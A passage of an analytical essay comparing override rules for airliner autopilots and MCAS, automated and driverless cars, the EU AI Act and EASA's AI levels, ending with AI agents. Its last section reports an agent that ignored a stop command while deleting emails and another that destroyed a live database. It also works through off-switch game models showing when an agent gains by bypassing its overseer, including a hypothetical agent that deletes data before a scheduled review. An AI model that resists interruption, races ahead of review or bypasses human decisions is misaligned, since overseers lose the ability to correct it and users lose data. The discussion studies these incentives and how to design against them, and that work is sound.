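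The investigators knew of no other case, in more than 28 million flight hours, in which this weakness had affected the flight path of an A330 or A340. That suggests the fault very rarely affects the flight path, but false data could also trigger the protection in other ways. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar values during a climb from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet.

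The Lufthansa crew eventually stopped the protection by switching off air data units, which made the computers revert to a mode with fewer protections. EASA then ordered an emergency procedure based on switching off two of the three units. This is much less direct than pressing an autopilot disconnect button, because the crew has to recognize that the protection is responding to a stall that isn't happening and then remove the data it depends on.

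### What MCAS did to the stabilizer

The Boeing 737 MAX had conventional controls linked by cables to hydraulic actuators, without Airbus-style limits. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. At high angles of attack, the engine housings produced extra lift ahead of the centre of gravity. The control column would then have become too light as the pilot pulled it back, making it easier to approach a stall.

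Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabilizer nose-down at high angles of attack. The pilot then had to keep pulling firmly to raise the nose further. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

In the original design, one MCAS activation could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds, about two-thirds of the speed of the automatic trim at Nagoya. MCAS stopped if the pilot used the trim switch on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore trigger it repeatedly.

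Suppose each activation moves the stabilizer s degrees nose-down and the pilot trims back r degrees before the next one. After n activations, the aircraft is out of trim by n(s − r) degrees. With k as the degrees of elevator needed to cancel one degree of stabilizer, and M as the nose-up elevator movement still available, the pilot can keep the aircraft in balance with the column only while:

kn(s − r) ≤ M

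If the pilot trims back less than MCAS adds each time, even a small difference accumulates until the column reaches its limit. For example, if the pilot trims back 2 degrees after every 2.5 degrees of MCAS movement, the aircraft is 3 degrees out of trim after six cycles.

Lion Air Flight 610 followed this pattern on 29 October 2018. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS with the trim switch more than 20 times, restoring most of the trim each time. Shortly before the crash, he handed control to the first officer, who trimmed back for shorter periods, and the stabilizer moved further nose-down with each cycle. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

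On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 gave a false reading soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS first activated about five seconds after the autopilot disengaged. The crew cut electrical power to the stabilizer trim with two switches, as Boeing's procedure instructed. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim and flying very fast, with thrust near the take-off setting, and the air loads were too high for them to turn the manual trim wheel. When electric trim was restored, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

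The Ethiopian investigators concentrated on MCAS, while the NTSB and its French counterpart argued that their final report gave too little attention to the crew's handling of speed and thrust. Both views can be right, since high speed made the trim wheel harder to turn, and the crew needed the wheel only because MCAS had put the aircraft out of trim.

### Why pulling the column did not stop it

On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop a stabilizer that was trimming the wrong way by moving the column in the opposite direction. Switches connected to the column interrupted the electric trim. If the automatic trim was moving nose-down, for example, pulling back stopped it. The pilot could do this instinctively, without having to know which system was moving the stabilizer.

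Boeing could not use this cutout for MCAS without defeating the purpose of MCAS, which was to trim nose-down at a high angle of attack, when a pilot is usually pulling back. Boeing therefore made MCAS bypass the switches. Pulling back had always stopped nose-down trim, but it did not stop the trim that MCAS commanded. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the Lion Air accident.

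As at Nagoya, the stabilizer moved against the pilots' inputs, but on the MAX it moved nose-down while they pulled, rather than nose-up while the pilot pushed. The first officer at Nagoya could stop further trimming by pressing the autopilot disconnect button. That button had no effect on MCAS, which ran only when the autopilot was off.

Boeing had also changed the cutout switches. On the previous generation, one switch cut off automatic trim but left the pilot's electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch cut off both, so a crew could not stop MCAS without also disabling the thumb switch they needed to correct its trim changes.

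### The version of the autopilot rule that applied to the MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 by amending an existing type certificate, as Boeing (2017) announced. In Europe, at least, the modern autopilot rule applies to the MAX, even though the first 737 was certified in 1967. EASA's *TCDS No. IM.A.120* (2025), the data sheet that records the 737's certification basis, lists the following versions for the MAX 8.

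| Requirement | Version applied in Europe |
|---|---|
| Flight guidance (25.1329) | CS-25 Amendment 11 |
| Equipment used by the crew (25.1302) | CS-25 Amendment 11 |
| Crew alerting (25.1322) | JAR-25 Change 13 |
| System safety (25.1309), in general | CS-25 Amendment 11 |
| System safety (25.1309), angle-of-attack sensor installations | JAR-25 Change 13 |

Amendment 11 took effect in July 2011, more than three years after Europe adopted the override rule, and the data sheet lists no exception for flight guidance. The American certification basis was part 25 up to Amendment 25-137, plus one later amendment. That range includes the 2006 rule, although the FAA allowed exceptions through Issue Paper G-1.

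The MAX was thus subject to the new European rule on overriding the autopilot, but older rules applied to its crew alerts and the installation of its angle-of-attack sensors. Paragraph (l) covers only the autopilot, so it did not apply to MCAS. The legal test was MCAS's function, and it worked as part of the flight controls when the autopilot was off. It did not matter that MCAS ran on the flight control computer, which EASA lists under the "Autoflight System".

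Extending paragraph (l) to all automatic functions might not have been enough to catch the problem with MCAS. The FAA proposed evaluating compliance with that paragraph in normal conditions, without existing failures. With a working sensor, MCAS would have trimmed nose-down only at a high angle of attack, where the pilot should lower the nose anyway. It became dangerous when the sensor failed, so an effective rule would have had to require an override test with false sensor data, repeated activations and the alerts that the same data would set off.

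### The assumption about pilot response

Boeing considered an erroneous MCAS activation in its safety assessment, but assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond correctly within about four seconds. It therefore rated the failure less severe than catastrophic. A congressional investigation later found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic.

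The NTSB examined this assumption in September 2019 and found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. In both accidents, the false reading also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and produced other alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots therefore had to recognise a trim problem during a false stall warning. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for all the alerts a failure could produce.

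The old autopilot rule relied on pilots to press the disconnect button before pushing on the control column. Boeing relied on them to trim, and then use the cutout switches, before the stabilizer had moved too far. Both approaches depended on trained pilots already knowing what was wrong.

### The 2020 redesign

In November 2020 the FAA ordered changes to the MAX before it could return to service in the United States. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that the pilot can always control pitch with the column alone.

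In the inequality above, the redesign sets n to one for each high-angle event and limits s so that ks stays below the available elevator movement, even if the pilot does not trim back. This limit matters most when the other safeguards fail. If both sensors were wrong in the same way, for example, MCAS could still activate, but the pilot could hold the nose up without first working out the cause.

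MCAS no longer has enough authority to overpower the pilot, which is close to what paragraph (l) achieves for autopilots. Pulling the column doesn't have to switch MCAS off, so the function can still help keep the column heavy at high angles of attack. The same solution would not suit every function, because envelope protection with so little authority might be unable to prevent a stall.

### The 2020 certification reform act

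Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers of transport aircraft to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. This definition is based on what a system does, so it includes MCAS and envelope protection as well as autopilots. The requirement does not give the pilot any new power to override these systems.

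The act also directed the FAA to require safety assessments of significant design changes, using realistic pilot response times. It set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify a new transport aircraft without a modern crew alerting system. In 2022 Congress removed that deadline for the remaining MAX models and, in exchange, required Boeing to give the whole MAX family another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for crews to silence a false stall warning.

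### The 2024 system safety rule

In August 2024 the FAA adopted a rule on system safety assessments, which took effect that September. Its binding text requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic failure condition, and it adds limits on combinations of failures that include a hidden one. For flight controls, designs must make the crew aware when the primary controls are near the limit of their authority. This requirement is closer to a binding out-of-trim alert than anything in section 25.1329. Such an alert could have helped a crew holding the column far back against the stabilizer, although it would have competed with the stick shaker for their attention.

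The rule also introduced section 25.302, on how system failures affect structural loads, twenty years after the FAA had planned to publish it with the 2004 autopilot proposal. The FAA had put the section on hold because of other priorities.

The ban on catastrophic single failures would not by itself have excluded MCAS. One faulty sensor could trigger it, but Boeing had not rated the failure as catastrophic, because it expected pilots to intervene in time. How manufacturers justify such expectations therefore matters at least as much as the limits on failures. The 2024 rule does not specify how many seconds manufacturers may assume pilots will take to respond, and a response time that is reasonable for an isolated fault could be far too short when several alarms are sounding.

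### Revising the changed product rule

The MAX accidents also led regulators to reconsider how they treat modified aircraft. In October 2019 a review team from ten aviation authorities recommended that the FAA and its counterparts evaluate how each change affects the whole aircraft. On the MAX, new engines had led to a new function, which depended on an old sensor installation and on crews reacting to older-style alerts. Assessing each part separately could miss how they combined.

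The FAA chartered a Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee in April 2024. Recommendations published by the FAA include new criteria for a significant change and a new definition of a product-level change. In its December 2024 report, the committee asked for more time to revise the examples in the guidance, and in its addendum it recommended updating them (Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, 2026).

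The new examples could matter more for override than the wording of the criteria, because applicants are likely to consult them first. If the FAA continues to treat a replacement autopilot as a minor change, companies could keep installing new equipment in old aircraft under a pre-2006 autopilot rule. The FAA could instead treat any change to how an automatic function responds to the pilot's controls as significant. That would cover a replacement autopilot with different override behaviour and a future function that, like MCAS, bypasses the column cutout.

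## Legal requirements to let people overrule automated cars and AI systems

Section 25.1329 protects trained pilots at the controls. Laws on automated cars and AI also require that people be able to overrule a machine, but the person may be an ordinary driver, a police officer at the roadside or an office worker. These laws can be compared with the aviation rule by asking whether they specify what input counts as an override, define a safe state afterwards, require a warning before a person has to take over, and require a test.

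### Cars with a driver

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes vehicle regulations that many countries, though not the United States, use to approve new cars. Its steering rule, Regulation 79, adopted driver override early. UNECE (2004) wrote that a driver could override any advanced steering assistance at any time "by deliberate action", for example to avoid an unforeseen object in the road.

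UNECE later amended its rules to limit the steering effort needed to override the emergency steering function to 50 newtons, about 11 pounds. This function steers automatically when the car detects a likely collision. The FAA's circular sets no maximum for aircraft, so a carmaker has less freedom than an aircraft manufacturer to choose a threshold that a weaker person would struggle to reach.

The evidence for the 50-newton limit came from industry. OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, reported a bench study with the suppliers' association CLEPA in which all participants agreed that people could easily handle the force. People testing a steering wheel on a bench presumably expect the resistance, so the study is weak evidence of how a startled driver would react.

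According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*, a later change to Regulation 79 let engineers measure the overriding force with a sensor inside the car or an external device such as a steering robot. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, the limit of 50 newtons at the rim corresponds to a torque of 9.5 newton-metres.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that control steering and speed together while the driver supervises and remains responsible. The regulation defines an override as any temporary intervention by the driver using the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering. The system may stay active during the override if it gives priority to the driver's input. How the system then responds depends on which control the driver used.

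| Driver's input | What it overrides | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Braking harder than the system | Speed control | Assistance stays off until the driver takes a separate action |
| Accelerating harder than the system | Speed control | Assistance resumes, based on the current maximum speed |
| Steering, with a required effort of no more than 50 newtons | Steering assistance | No rule on when it resumes; the system may allow small corrections, such as avoiding a pothole |

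Treating braking differently from accelerating is sensible because a driver who brakes may have seen a danger that the system missed, and that danger may still be there after the driver releases the pedal.

A steering system could build up opposition to the driver, as the automatic trim did at Nagoya. Suppose its torque depends partly on the car's present distance e from the centre of the lane, and partly on that distance added up over time. If the driver holds the car at a constant distance for t seconds, the torque is:

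T = Pe + Iet

P and I are constants chosen by the designer. The second term grows while the driver resists, so the car could swerve when the driver lets go. The regulation's 50-newton limit restricts this build-up because it still applies in full during a long override.

Regulation 171 also limits how abruptly the system can steer. Lateral jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, may not average more than 5 m/s³ over half a second. The system therefore takes more than half a second to go from no sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² (about 0.3 g), the usual limit for cars. Section 25.1329 grades disturbances as minor or significant but gives no comparable figure.

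The system must tell the driver "with appropriate lead time" when it detects that the car is approaching the limits of what it can handle. If the car reaches those limits and begins to drift over a lane marking, the system must warn the driver and avoid suddenly withdrawing its steering support. These requirements are binding, unlike the FAA's similar advice to alert pilots before an autopilot disengages.

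UNECE also requires the car to check that the driver is able to intervene. Above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away must get a prompt within five seconds and a stronger one within another three. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop within another ten seconds. This sequence can take 18 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 650 metres. The monitoring shows whether the driver is looking at the road, but UNECE acknowledges that it cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

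Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which UNECE describes as "in primary control of the vehicle" when activated. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that the system takes over the driving on motorway-type roads. The driver may be doing something else, so an accidental knock on the wheel could be dangerous. To prevent unintentional steering overrides, Regulation 157 requires a threshold of both force and duration, but leaves the figures to the manufacturer.

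If the driver steers past that threshold while holding the wheel, the system deactivates. Pressing the brake or accelerator firmly enough prompts a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car normally begins a manoeuvre to stop itself after at least ten seconds.

Unlike section 25.1329, Regulation 157 includes an exception that allows the system to weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. This protects against a panicked swerve into the next lane, but it has the same weakness as the firm envelope limits on some airliners. If the car's sensors have missed the obstacle the driver is trying to avoid, the system could block the correct response.

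### Cars without a driver

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the robotaxi company Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. Five days earlier, a Waymo car in San Francisco had tried to get around California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

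Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson who attributed the ban to "recurring incursions" into active construction zones rather than to the patrol-car incident. Three Waymo cars had entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

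Still, the patrol-car incident shows a problem that an autopilot rule never has to address. The officers were trying to control the car from outside by positioning their own vehicles. This works with human drivers, who understand what a line of patrol cars means, but it works with a driverless car only if the software recognises the situation and responds correctly.

Waymo's safety record does not settle whether officials can control its cars. The company says that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure covers all kinds of driving, and encounters with officers directing traffic are probably a tiny part of that driving. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, pointed out that the software changes constantly, so data from older miles may reveal little about how the current cars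 perform.

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* gives passengers no formal part in overruling the car, defining a passenger as an occupant "who has no role in the operation of that vehicle". It distinguishes between two kinds of staff who can intervene from elsewhere: remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time, and remote assistants, who give the car information, advice or new goals.

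Officials on the road usually have to go through the manufacturer's remote staff to control an automated car. Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, took effect on 1 July 2026 and requires manufacturers to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the manufacturer has fitted an override inside the car, police and firefighters must also have access to it.

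Emergency officials can also send a manufacturer a geofencing message, an instruction to keep its cars out of an area. The manufacturer has two minutes to pass it to its fleet. At 65 mph, a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds and more than two miles in two minutes. These powers help clear a street around a fire, but they are too slow to stop a car that is already driving around a patrol vehicle.

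The ban also overruled the cars, and it affected the whole fleet. Until April 2026, the DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise robotaxis blocked emergency responders in 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced narrower powers, including the power to limit location, speed and fleet size.

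The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Under its regulations, this term applies when severe injury is substantially likely unless the department restricts or stops operations before finishing its investigation. The department can therefore act before proving what went wrong, much as a pilot can push on the column before knowing why the nose is rising. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

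A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different weakness in remote control. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

The difficulty is one of numbers. If N cars need help at once, R people are available and each case takes t minutes, the last cars wait about:

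(N/R − 1)t

If 300 cars need help at once and 30 people handle them at three minutes per case, the last cars wait 27 minutes, while the law allows 30 seconds for answering the telephone. An airliner carries its own pilots, so a fault that affects many aircraft at once does not make any of them wait for someone to take control.

California has tried to address this in a law that takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), manufacturers will need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. If a commercial car has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to turn it off, move it as directed, or put it in neutral so that an official can move it.

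SB 1246 does not appear to require an override inside the car. The summary in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), apparently based on an earlier draft, describes a manual system for emergency steering and braking and at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars. The legislative digest of the enacted text on the same page mentions neither. Without an override in the car, an official depends on the radio link and the person at the other end.

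However, an override that anyone can use has its own dangers. In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The method was reliable and needed no training, but it gave control to people with no authority over traffic.

Stopping isn't always safe either. California's regulations define a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition", but the legislature found that stopped cars blocking lanes can delay ambulances and fire engines. In October 2023 a Cruise car stopped after hitting a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet. The 2026 law at least lets an official choose whether to move the car or keep it still.

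### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the safety of water or electricity supplies. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk unless someone builds it into a system for such a purpose.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

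In recruitment, for example, a manager can disregard the AI's ranking and choose independently, override it by changing the ranking, or reverse it by withdrawing a rejection the system has already produced. Stopping the system prevents further rankings but leaves its earlier rejections in place.

At Nagoya, disengaging the autopilots did not undo their trimming, which shows why the power to reverse matters. Article 14 is broader than section 25.1329 in this respect, although it refers to reversing the system's output, not the consequences. For example, if a manager withdraws an AI system's rejection of an applicant after the job has gone to someone else, the applicant still does not get the job.

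The article does not specify how a system must behave while a person is overriding it. Suppose an AI controls the pressure in a water network and an operator opens a valve by hand. The AI could respond by closing other valves to restore its target pressure. The operator could still override the AI or press stop, but by then the other valves might be in dangerous positions. Under Section 25.1329, a comparable state in an aircraft would be a potential hazard. An authority applying the AI Act would have to rely on its general requirements for effective oversight and risk management.

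Other wording leaves developers considerable freedom. People must have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a developer may leave some oversight measures to the organisation using the system. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a junior employee may have an override button but not be free in practice to contradict the system.

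Such flexibility is hard to avoid in a law that covers both medical devices and software for sorting job applications, because no single force or reaction time would suit every system. Technical standards could supply the missing detail, as the FAA's circular does for autopilots, and a system that follows the Act's official standards is presumed to comply. The general wording also assumes that a system will stop when commanded, which may not hold for AI agents that resist being stopped.

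As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because the standards were late. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, an exemption similar to the one for older aircraft.

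Article 14 also does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves largely to their own safety laws. But the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new rules on AI under those laws.

### EASA's proposals for AI in aviation

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It is meant to give aviation a way to meet standards like those in the AI Act. The proposal builds on an EASA concept paper from March 2024, which divides AI into levels according to the tasks it performs and the authority the human user keeps.

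| Level | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports decisions | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions as the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the user as a safeguard | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The user's power to override therefore shrinks as the AI takes on more of the task. At Level 3A, the user depends on the system to alert them when it needs help. This demands a lot of the system, because it may fail to detect its own mistake. The Evergreen Boeing 747's autopilot, for example, stayed engaged throughout the roll it had probably caused.

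At Level 3B, the user cannot override the AI at all. Aviation already has functions like this that do not use AI, such as the stall protection on Qantas Flight 72. EASA has previously suggested that such a system could maintain safety when humans can no longer oversee it, for example if a pilot becomes incapacitated.

The 2025 proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it does not settle when EASA should approve an AI that pilots cannot overrule. The levels also do not determine whether an override is safe. Even if a pilot has full authority over a Level 2A system, overriding it may cause a dangerous disturbance. If the AI counted as part of the flight guidance system, existing rules such as CS 25.1329 would have to limit that disturbance.

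### The four questions compared

In the table, "warning" means a signal given before a person has to take control, and excludes signals that only indicate that the machine has disengaged.

| Text | Input that counts as an override | Safe state afterwards | Warning beforehand | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 25.1329 (aircraft) | A force on the controls; no figure in the rule | No potential hazard; limits on the disturbance at disengagement | In guidance only | Required demonstration; details in guidance |
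| UN Regulation 79 (steering) | Steering, at no more than 50 N | No general definition | Yes, for emergency steering, at the latest as it starts | Yes |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Braking, or steering past a set force and duration | The driver in control, or a stopped car | Yes, normally at least 10 seconds | Yes |
| UN Regulation 171 (driver assistance) | Brake, accelerator or steering, the last at no more than 50 N | A car the driver can control | Yes, when the system detects an approaching limit | Yes |
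| California section 38751 (driverless cars) | A call, a geofencing message or an in-car override if fitted | Stopped or moved, as an official directs | No | Manufacturer certifies compliance; no specific override test |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A "stop" button or similar; otherwise unspecified | A "safe state", undefined | No specific warning | General testing under Article 9; no specific override test |
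| EASA's AI levels | Unspecified | Unspecified | Only at Level 3A | None in the levels themselves |

UN Regulation 171 has the most complete requirements for override. It is stricter than section 25.1329 in limiting the force a driver needs to override the steering and in making the earlier warning compulsory. It can be this specific because cars have similar controls and a driver within reach of them. Section 25.1329 is stricter about what happens after an override, because its ban on potential hazards also applies when the pilot lets go of the controls.

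California's rules specify who must answer the telephone and how quickly, but they give much less detail on proving that the car will then follow instructions. A manufacturer must describe in its safety case how it trains remote staff, how it tested for delays in the radio link and how it rehearses its response to incidents. It could run those rehearsals with a few cars on a quiet day and miss the kind of queue that formed during the San Francisco power cut.

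Article 14 leaves the most to later standards. Those standards could require each developer to list the inputs that override its system, state what the system does after each one, and test those inputs with people who are not expecting a fault, although they could not prescribe one input for every kind of AI. These requirements would be similar to the FAA's approach to force disconnects. A developer would have to show what happens after someone presses the stop button, including what happens to any action the system has already begun.

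## How far the aviation approach applies to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a long task on its own, using software tools to read files, run programs or change records. A user can interrupt it partway, much as a pilot can push against an engaged autopilot. The argument for treating the two cases alike has two premises:

1. People intervene without following the approved procedure.
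2. A system that treats an intervention as an error to correct will work against it.

It concludes that developers should design for intervention and test it as a normal event.

Aviation gives good evidence that people skip the procedure, since even pilots who knew they should disengage the autopilot first sometimes pushed or pulled on the controls instead. Most users of AI agents have had no comparable training. An incident in February 2026 suggests that even expertise may not help. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them. When she told it from her phone to stop, it carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it.

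An AI agent is less certain than an autopilot to work against the person overriding it. An autopilot opposes the pilot because its control loop corrects any departure from the selected mode. A language model receives a stop request as text, and it may stop, ask a question or carry on. Its response depends on its training and instructions, so developers have to measure how it responds.

Section 25.1329 protects a pilot from the consequences of an override but doesn't require the autopilot to obey, so the analogy supports making interventions safe. To show that an agent should obey every intervention, one would also have to show that the people intervening are right often enough.

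### An agent stopped halfway through a database migration

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent copies the records in batches, compares the two databases, switches the company's website to the new one and deletes the old one. Halfway through, an employee notices that some addresses are wrong. She corrects a few by hand in the new database, then types "stop".

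| Part | At Nagoya | In the migration | A possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | A push on the column, which did not disengage the autopilots | A correction by hand, then a typed message | The agent responds to whatever people are likely to try first |
| Work that continues | The trim moved the stabilizer against the pilot | Copying continues, and the agent reverses the corrections | Stopping the agent also stops every job it has started |
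| State left behind | An aircraft badly out of trim | Records divided between two databases | One complete database stays in use |
| Warning | No active alert about the stabilizer | None before the old database disappears | An alert and a pause before any irreversible step |

The employee's corrections are the closest match to a pilot's override. When the agent compares the databases, it finds that her addresses differ from the originals. If it treats every difference as a copying error, it restores the wrong addresses each time she corrects them. As with the automatic trim, every component is working as designed. The developer could prevent this by making the agent leave any record that a person has edited unchanged until someone decides which version is right.

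Typing "stop" may end the agent's own activity without ending the copying programs it has launched. The longer they run, the worse the state they may leave. Suppose they copy c records a minute, a fraction u of all records changes each minute, and nothing passes later changes on to the new database. After t minutes, the number of outdated copies is roughly:

cut²/2

If a migration copies 10,000 records a minute and one record in 10,000 changes each minute, about 1,800 copies are outdated after an hour and 7,200 after two. Doubling the time quadruples the repair work, although the migration looks equally smooth throughout.

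Database transactions already offer a partial remedy. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the agent works in transactions and keeps the website on the old database until the migration is finished, the employee can stop it at almost any moment without harming customers. The limit on transients serves the same purpose in an aircraft. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also calls for a "safe state" after a stop, but developers have to work out what that means for each task.

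A transaction can't restore the old database once the agent has deleted it and its backups, so the warning has to come before the deletion. SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test copy, and that backups restored only part of the data. The agent admitted its mistake afterwards. If an alert had named the database before the deletion, the developer might have caught the error.

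A test modelled on the FAA's would stop the agent at many points, first with a polite message, then more abruptly, and finally by cutting its power. Engineers would check the database after each stop. They would also repeat the test with an employee who edits records but never says "stop".

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested parts of this in *When Users Change Their Mind* by interrupting six models partway through tasks on websites, including an online shop and a coding platform. In one version, the user supplied a missing requirement when the agent was about 60% of the way through. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, then completed 55% of the 165 tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the requirement. The model clearly used the new information, but this comparison doesn't show how many tasks it would have completed with the full request from the start.

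*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested five families of models and found that strong performance on uninterrupted problems did not reliably carry over to interrupted ones. It concluded that interruptibility is a separate capability that needs its own tests. A company therefore can't assume that an agent with an excellent record of completed migrations will respond well when one is stopped partway through.

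### The off-switch game

The Nagoya autopilots responded to the aircraft's pitch and did not predict what the pilots would do. A capable agent may be able to predict an intervention and act before it happens. For example, if it reads that a manager will review the migration at five o'clock, it could delete the old database at half past four. A test that begins when the person intervenes would miss this, so researchers have also asked whether an agent would have a reason to prevent the intervention.

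*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model in which a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but doesn't know U.

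If the human always makes the right choice, the action goes ahead only when U is positive. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with its best alternative, is:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the expected value given the robot's beliefs. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For example, suppose the agent believes that deleting the old database has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Deleting it at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 8, because the human blocks the harmful deletion.

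The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g its benefit if good and l its cost if bad. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case. If acting at once is better than switching off, waiting is still the best choice only when:

e < (1 − p)l / [pg + (1 − p)l]

In the example, the agent has a reason to bypass the off switch if the human is wrong more than 43% of the time. If the agent is 99% sure that the deletion is good, that threshold falls to 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and also found that a confident agent with an unreliable overseer has a reason to bypass the off switch.

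The model depends on strong assumptions. It assumes the robot is already trying to serve the human, so it doesn't cover an agent that has learned some other goal. It also assumes that asking the human has no drawback, that the choice happens only once, and that the human's decision is the robot's only source of further information about U. If the robot could learn U in another way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn U, and then decide for itself.

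Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covered any pattern of beliefs and human error, and showed that five statistics determine what the robot will do. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argued that an agent might not defer, either because it does not value learning what people want or because it is not certain that the human's decision would reveal this.

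The most important extension for the migration is about what each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) includes the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The values of running the code are as follows.

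| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always waits, the human should approve only on version 2.0, which gives the human an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs the version 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has the riskier version 2.0 code, the human's average rises to 1.75, even though the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

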